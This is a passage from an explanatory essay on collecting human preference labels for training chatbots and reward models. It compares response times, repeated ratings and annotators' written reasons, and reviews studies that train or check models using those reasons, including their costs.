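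Response time is cheaper to record. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) points out that people who strongly prefer to skip a product tend to do so quickly. A slow choice, by contrast, often means that the options seemed about equally good. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a model in which evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold and the person decides. If r is the difference between the two scores, the simplest version gives:

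P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2r))  
average decision time = tanh(r) / r

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as r grows, so larger differences lead to faster decisions. Without the times, the model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model, apart from the scale of the scores.

| Difference between scores (r) | Chance of picking A | Average decision time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
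| 2 | 98% | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |

When the difference rises from 2 to 3, the chance of picking A hardly changes, and a developer would need hundreds of labels to detect the change. But the average decision time falls by almost a third. Decision times are therefore most useful when preferences are strong and nearly everyone picks the same answer.

Knowing the strength of a preference could also help with the length-and-accuracy example. An annotator who goes by accuracy should find pair 1 easier than pair 2, and one who goes by length should find pair 2 easier, although both make the same picks. Asking annotators to rate the strength of each preference would provide similar evidence, but the extra question might itself affect the judgement. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites research showing that models generalise better when they learn how strong preferences are as well as which option people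 prefer. But knowing the strength can only help developers choose between explanations they have already thought of.

Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on choices between images, not on chatbot answers. With text, response time includes reading time, so an annotator may be slow because the answers are long rather than because the choice is hard. Asking for a reason before the choice would make the problem worse, since response time would also include writing time.

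### When there may be no settled preference

These methods all assume that the annotator had a preference to recover. The repeated ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM and PluriHarms test this assumption more directly. In PluriHarms, when the same person rated two similar requests, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 240 of 673 pairs. Some of these differences were reasonable, because one request was more harmful than the other. But when the researchers considered the two requests equivalent in meaning, 16.7% of the pairs of ratings still differed by more than 30 points.

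The paper's inconsistency rates for PRISM vary widely. In the main analysis, 20% of 683 pairs of ratings were inconsistent, but in an appendix check described as using the same similarity threshold, 55% of 43,933 were. The larger set may include different answers to similar requests, which an annotator could reasonably rate differently.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which someone had given different ratings to the same exchange. They judged that in 25 cases the person had no real preference, as with a routine greeting. In 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, for example about whether a neutral reply was balanced or evasive. They attributed four cases to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. The researchers assigned these categories from their own reading of each exchange, based partly on its type of content.

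They also argue that the inconsistency is systematic. For each annotator in PluriHarms, they compared how much the harm ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied within random sets of requests that the same person had rated. The less variable half of annotators rated requests 13.19 points more harmful on average. In simulations with five annotators per request, they report that leaving out the more variable half changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. Their appendix counts 17 requests and does not explain how the two figures are related.

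If the more variable annotators were only making random mistakes, the two halves should have given similar average ratings. However, variation within a theme is a questionable measure of inconsistency. An annotator who rates a harmless question about privacy at 10 and a request for help with stalking at 90 will vary a lot, but may be good at telling them apart. The 13-point gap may therefore partly reflect different ways of judging harm.

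Asking for a reason could reveal when a label doesn't express a settled preference. An annotator who has to explain why one greeting is better than another may realise they have no reason and write that both are fine, as some annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference did. The developer could then record a tie, but only if annotators can say they have no preference without a reviewer rejecting their work.

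Asking for a reason could also hide an annotator's lack of preference. Almost any two answers differ in some way, so an annotator who must give a reason can pick one of the differences. Many of the crowdworkers in Wu's experiment justified a reply they had not chosen. A label with a specific reason attached looks like a considered preference, so a developer may trust it more than a bare label. Remembering the reason may also lead annotators to repeat their choice, so asking again would no longer reveal that they had no preference.

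Writing a reason might also settle an unsettled view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that deliberation may do this for questions about values. The second label would then accurately record what the annotator now thinks, though the request for a reason had helped to form that view.

A developer could test whether giving reasons reveals or hides a lack of preference by having two groups judge the same pairs twice, some weeks apart, with only one group giving reasons. If giving reasons reveals it, that group should report more ties than the other, and its remaining choices should change less between the two rounds. If giving reasons hides it, the group should report fewer ties, and people may give different reasons for the same choice in each round. If the group's choices are more stable, the developer could then reword the answers without changing their content. Choices based on a settled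 preference should change less after the rewording than choices that depend on remembering a phrase.

Repeating some items is much cheaper than collecting a reason for every label. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

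## Training models with and without written reasons

The Bradley–Terry model cannot use written reasons, so developers who want to train on them have to change the method. They can train a chatbot to predict the written reason along with the preference, or train a reward model to write a reason before giving a verdict. They can also let the reward model write its own reasons and reward it when these match the annotators'.

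Results also depend on who wrote the reasons. In several experiments, a language model wrote them after seeing which answer was preferred. These experiments can test whether the extra text helps training, but not whether annotators' introspection helps, because no annotator was asked to introspect.

### Predicting the reason as well as the preference

Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, add reasons to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a chatbot on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score depends on how much more likely the chatbot has become to write it:

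score(y) = β × ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here x is the request and y is the answer. π is the probability that the chatbot now gives the answer, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy made before this training, and β is a constant that scales the result. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula. With a reason added, the penalty for one comparison is:

penalty = −ln σ(score(y_w) − score(y_l)) − γ × ln π(r | x, y_w beats y_l)

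The preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Bradley–Terry model. The part before γ is the ordinary DPO penalty. The remaining term is small when the chatbot, given the two answers and the winner, assigns a high probability to the recorded reason r. The constant γ sets how much the reason counts.

In the deposit example, suppose Answer A's score is 1 point above Answer B's and the annotator picked A. The preference part of the penalty is 0.31. If the chatbot gives the reason "A is kinder" a probability of 5% and γ is 0.1, the reason adds 0.30. Training might raise that probability to 20%, which cuts the reason's contribution to 0.16 without making the chatbot any more likely to write A. Reasons can influence the chatbot's answers only indirectly, through the network that produces both.

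The penalty for a long reason can also far outweigh the preference part. If the chatbot gives each word of a 50-word reason a probability of 50%, the reason's penalty before multiplying by γ is about 35, more than 100 times the preference part. Developers therefore need to use a small γ or average the penalty over the words.

Just and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback, with up to 12,000 training comparisons from each. In the main experiments, the model they were training, Mistral-7B-Instruct, also wrote the reasons. GPT-4o then judged which chatbot gave better answers to 512 test requests.

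On the Orca dataset, the chatbot trained with ordinary DPO stopped improving after about 9,000 comparisons, when its answers beat those of the chatbot before preference training about 60% of the time. The chatbot trained with reasons reached that level after 3,000 comparisons and went on to win more than 66% of the time. It also beat the chatbot trained without reasons more than 60% of the time on both datasets.

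The content of the reasons mattered. When the researchers trained a chatbot on reasons shuffled between comparisons, it lost to one trained on the original reasons 99% of the time. A chatbot trained on reasons with their meaning reversed lost 87% of the time. But an annotator's mistaken reason is usually relevant and plausible, so these tests don't show how much harm confabulated reasons would do.

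Generated reasons may also introduce preferences that did not drive the original choices. On Orca, the chatbot trained with reasons wrote answers less than a fifth as long as the chatbot trained without them. Just and colleagues observe that answers become much shorter when the reasons mention conciseness. If people had chosen the shorter answers because they were more accurate, a language model that attributed those choices to brevity would teach the chatbot to aim for brevity instead of accuracy.

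People had little part in the UltraFeedback test, because language models chose the preferred answers, explained the choices and judged the results. According to Wang and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied the dataset's preferences.

Just and colleagues also argue mathematically that reasons reduce the number of examples a model needs, but their argument assumes that the reason can be predicted almost exactly from which answer won. This limits the whole dataset to little more than two reasons, such as "the first is better" and "the second is better". Reasons that distinguish accuracy from length would break the assumption. The argument also concerns a model that is given the reason before it predicts the preference, whereas the chatbots in the experiments learned to predict the reason from the preference.

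Training a model to reproduce one particular reason may not help when several others are equally plausible. Dey, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *PALMs*, therefore included reasons in the training text but excluded their words from the training loss. They took the choices from the Community Alignment dataset. Although it also contains annotators' own explanations, they had a language model write new reasons based on each annotator's choice and background. They describe these as plausible explanations, not as facts about what the annotator thought.

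The researchers trained a model for each of five countries and tested how closely its answers about personality, culture, values and morality resembled those of people there. On a scale from 0 to 1, the American model scored 0.683 without reasons, 0.699 with ordinary generated reasons, and 0.726 with reasons that drew on psychological theories, such as theories of personality and moral intuition. Across the five countries, ordinary reasons added only 0.012 to 0.023, and in India and Brazil the gain was smaller than the margin of error. The larger gains depended on theories the researchers supplied, so those gains don't show that annotators' explanations would help as much.

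### Training on annotators' own justifications

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained a model on annotators' written reasons. The 70-billion-parameter model learned to read two answers, write a justification and then name the better answer. They also trained the same starting model to name the better answer without writing a justification, and trained ordinary Bradley–Terry reward models. The table shows each model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test with 2,985 pairs of answers.

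| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A justification, then a verdict | 88.1% | 94.4% | 82.2% | 90.9% | 84.9% |
| A verdict only | 90.0% | 96.1% | 80.0% | 93.1% | 90.9% |
| A score for each answer (Bradley–Terry) | 91.5% | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |

Training on justifications lowered overall accuracy by about two points compared with training on verdicts alone. The gap between either model and the Bradley–Terry model has more to do with the task. Wang and colleagues suspect that comparing two answers at once is harder than scoring each separately. Their best reward model reached 94.1%, but it also learned from annotators' helpfulness ratings.

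Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn why one answer is better more effectively from the labels than from people's explanations. Another possibility is that explanations of everyday answers may not have been much use for maths and code. The model trained on justifications had its largest loss on reasoning, which covers those subjects. It did slightly better on Chat-Hard, which requires telling good everyday answers from very good ones and is closest to what the annotators judged.

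RewardBench is also a questionable test of mathematical judgement. Wang and colleagues later stopped using it, partly because its right and wrong maths answers are formatted differently, so a model could tell them apart without checking the calculations. They had also trained on only about 6,600 comparisons, and they caution that a different dataset or more structured reasons could change the result.

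All the labels in this experiment came from annotators who had to write justifications. If that requirement changed the labels, it changed them for both models, so the comparison measures only the value of the written justifications.

HelpSteer3-Preference used reinforcement learning to train reward models that write a critique before giving a score. These models wrote their own critiques instead of learning to reproduce annotators' justifications. Compared with ordinary scoring, the best results rose from 82.4% to 84.2% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a model notices small errors, and from 73.7% to 75.1% on JudgeBench, which tests judgements of correctness. The critiques may not explain the whole improvement, because the critique-writing models started from a different language model after the one used for ordinary scoring had not worked. Each judgement also required more than 100 times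 as much computing, which is a drawback for RLHF.

### Checking a model's reasons

A reward model can pick the right answer for a bad reason. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used annotators' reasons to look for such cases. They took 250 examples from each of four subject areas in HelpSteer3, another group's dataset, and had GPT-5 split the annotators' explanations into separate points. Nineteen language models then each chose between the answers and listed their five main reasons. The researchers measured what share of the annotators' points each list covered.

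In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. Annotators preferred Answer B because Answer A left out the product's name, exceeded the limit and used hashtags, although they noted that B didn't mention playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and its smaller o3-mini both picked B. The reasons o3 gave matched three of the annotators' four points, while those o3-mini gave matched none and included B's emojis and clear labels as strengths.

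Across the whole test, o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its reasons matched the annotators' points almost 50% less well. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the points. The models' other reasons may still have been right, since annotators leave things out. If Nisbett and Wilson are right about how people explain their choices, some of the annotators' reasons may not have caused their preferences.

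Wang, Liu and colleagues then rewarded models for giving reasons that matched. The reward for the reasons is higher when matching ones come early in the list:

reward = verdict × (sum of the precision at each match) / (number of annotators' points)

The verdict counts as 1 if it agrees with the label and 0 if it does not, so a wrong verdict makes the reward zero. Precision at each reason is the share of the model's reasons up to that point that match the annotators' points. Suppose the annotators made four points and the model lists three reasons, of which the first and third match. If the verdict is right, the reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. Moving the third reason to second place raises the reward to 0.5.

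Compared with the same training when it rewarded only verdicts, this raised average accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench from 76.8% to 82.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model. Rewarding only the reasons did not work, because the model learned to give verdicts that contradicted them.

Training on verdicts alone also made the model's reasons worse. The share of annotators' points that the model matched fell from 25% to 21%, whereas training on both verdicts and reasons raised it to 37%. After training on verdicts alone, the share of the model's reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%.

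*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar benefit for two smaller models, using a looser measure of how much each model's main arguments overlap with the annotators'. On HelpSteer3 validation data, both models did better when their reward included this overlap than when it depended only on the verdict.

These results are more encouraging than those for HelpSteer2-Preference, perhaps because the models had to cover the annotators' points but could use their own wording. But the newer dataset is also larger and includes technical subjects, so the training method may not fully explain the difference.

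The points also leave out much of what annotators might say about tone. The researchers told GPT-5 to keep specific evidence and discard general subjective statements when it split up the explanations. In the deposit example, it would probably keep "B gives the steps in order" and discard "A just sounds kinder". The researchers also counted a model's reason as faulty if it concerned only format, length or tone. These rules make sense for checking facts, but they could teach a reward model to ignore qualities that people care about and find hard to explain.

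### Judging creative writing

If some preferences are hard to put into words, a judge that writes out its reasoning might match people's judgements of stories less well than one that only gives a score. The results of two studies of creative writing seem to conflict on this.

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, trained judge models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts. They counted the story with clearly more upvotes as preferred, but only if it was posted later than the other, since older stories have had more time to collect votes. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories did not win more often.

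On 2,480 new pairs, the best judge that only gave scores agreed with the voters 78% of the time. A judge that just named the better story did almost as well. When judges were trained to write reasons first, agreement fell to 72%. Larger judges of this kind reached only 74%.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which contains 1,800 pairs of texts in English and Chinese. The researchers removed texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes and excluded pairs that differed greatly in length. Reward models that only gave scores agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average, close to chance. The paper contrasts this with 81.8% for reward models that reason first.

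However, the 81.8% is one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the other two reasoning models scored between 50.3% and 62.6%. Averaging all three models over both languages, as the paper does for the scoring models, gives about 65%. General-purpose language models with extra reasoning ability did no better than those without it. One of the English results for the scoring models may also be a copying error, because two models have the same accuracy in seven of the eight genres.

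| | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Stories by Reddit users | Creative texts by language models |
| Source of preferences | Reddit votes | Trained expert annotators |
| Training of the judges | On the same pairs | On different data |
| Agreement without reasoning | 78% | 52.7% on average |
| Agreement with reasoning first | 72% | About 65% on average |

LitBench is the better test of the effect of reasoning, because its judges were trained on the same pairs. The reward models in WritingPreferenceBench differed in much more than whether they reasoned. For example, one of the scoring models, AceMath, was designed for maths, which probably explains why it judged poetry badly.

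The reasons used in LitBench may also have been poor. GPT-4.1 wrote them, and when it judged the stories itself, it agreed with the voters only 70% of the time. A judge trained on them could have learned some of GPT-4.1's mistakes. Fein and colleagues have therefore shown that these reasons did harm, but whether readers' own reasons would do the same remains open.

The two groups may also have judged differently. Reddit users could vote for a story without explaining why. The annotators in *Beyond Correctness* had eight hours of training, scored texts against written criteria and had to justify sample judgements before they could take part. Their preferences may have been easier for a model to reproduce by reasoning in words. Testing this would require both groups to judge the same stories.

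In Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough, Wang, Liu and colleagues also used their reward models to train a chatbot. The version trained with annotators' reasons scored 69.1% on creative tasks in an automated test, compared with 62.0% for the version trained on verdicts alone. But the researchers attribute the improvement to requirements such as word limits, which a model can check without literary taste.

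### What reasons cost

Suppose, for illustration, that choosing an answer takes one minute and writing a reason takes another. In 100 hours, annotators could produce 6,000 labels without reasons or 3,000 with them. In general, if a choice takes c minutes and a reason adds r minutes, each label with a reason takes as long as 1 + r/c labels without one.

In studies of other tasks, the time added by giving reasons varies widely. At the speeds McDonnell and colleagues recorded, experienced workers would produce about 13,300 plain ratings of web pages in 100 hours, or 12,400 with copied passages. In Zaidan and colleagues' study, giving reasons doubled the time. Explaining a preference between two chatbot answers could take even longer, especially when developers set a minimum length.

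With the illustrative times, a label with a reason has to be at least as useful for training as two labels without. The results of Just and colleagues on Orca seem to meet this requirement easily, since models trained on 3,000 comparisons with reasons did about as well as models trained on 9,000 without. But a language model wrote those reasons. A developer could spend all 100 hours on plain labels and have a model add reasons to all 6,000, so paying annotators to write reasons only makes sense if their reasons are better than the model's.

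In HelpSteer2-Preference, training on the justifications reduced overall accuracy even with the same number of comparisons, so collecting them for that use would not have been worth any extra time. Wang, Liu and colleagues' matching method improved accuracy, but they did not test how many additional labels without reasons would have had the same effect.

How the request for reasons changes the labels may matter more than how many labels there are. In the deposit example, the eight switches to Answer B would shift an estimate of what users prefer by eight percentage points away from the true value. Chance error is much smaller, with a standard error of about 0.6 points for 6,000 independent labels and 0.8 for 3,000.

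A smaller set of labels with reasons could be more useful than a larger set without them when annotators have to check facts and would miss mistakes if they didn't write reasons. More labels without reasons would only measure their uncorrected judgement more precisely. Reasons are also valuable when the preferred answers consistently differ from the rejected ones in several ways, such as length and accuracy. For judgements of tone, or when the training method ignores the text of the reasons, the larger set is usually better.

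A developer can collect reasons for only some comparisons. With the illustrative times, 100 hours would be enough for 4,000 plain labels and 1,000 with reasons. *EnGRICH* (2026) describes a training method that can use such a mixture. The method trains an extra model on the comparisons that have human critiques to predict how closely a judge's reasons would match a person's. Those predictions then help to reward the judge on comparisons that have only labels. The developer should choose the 1,000 comparisons at random, because reasons collected only for easy or technical cases may be a poor guide to the other 4,000.
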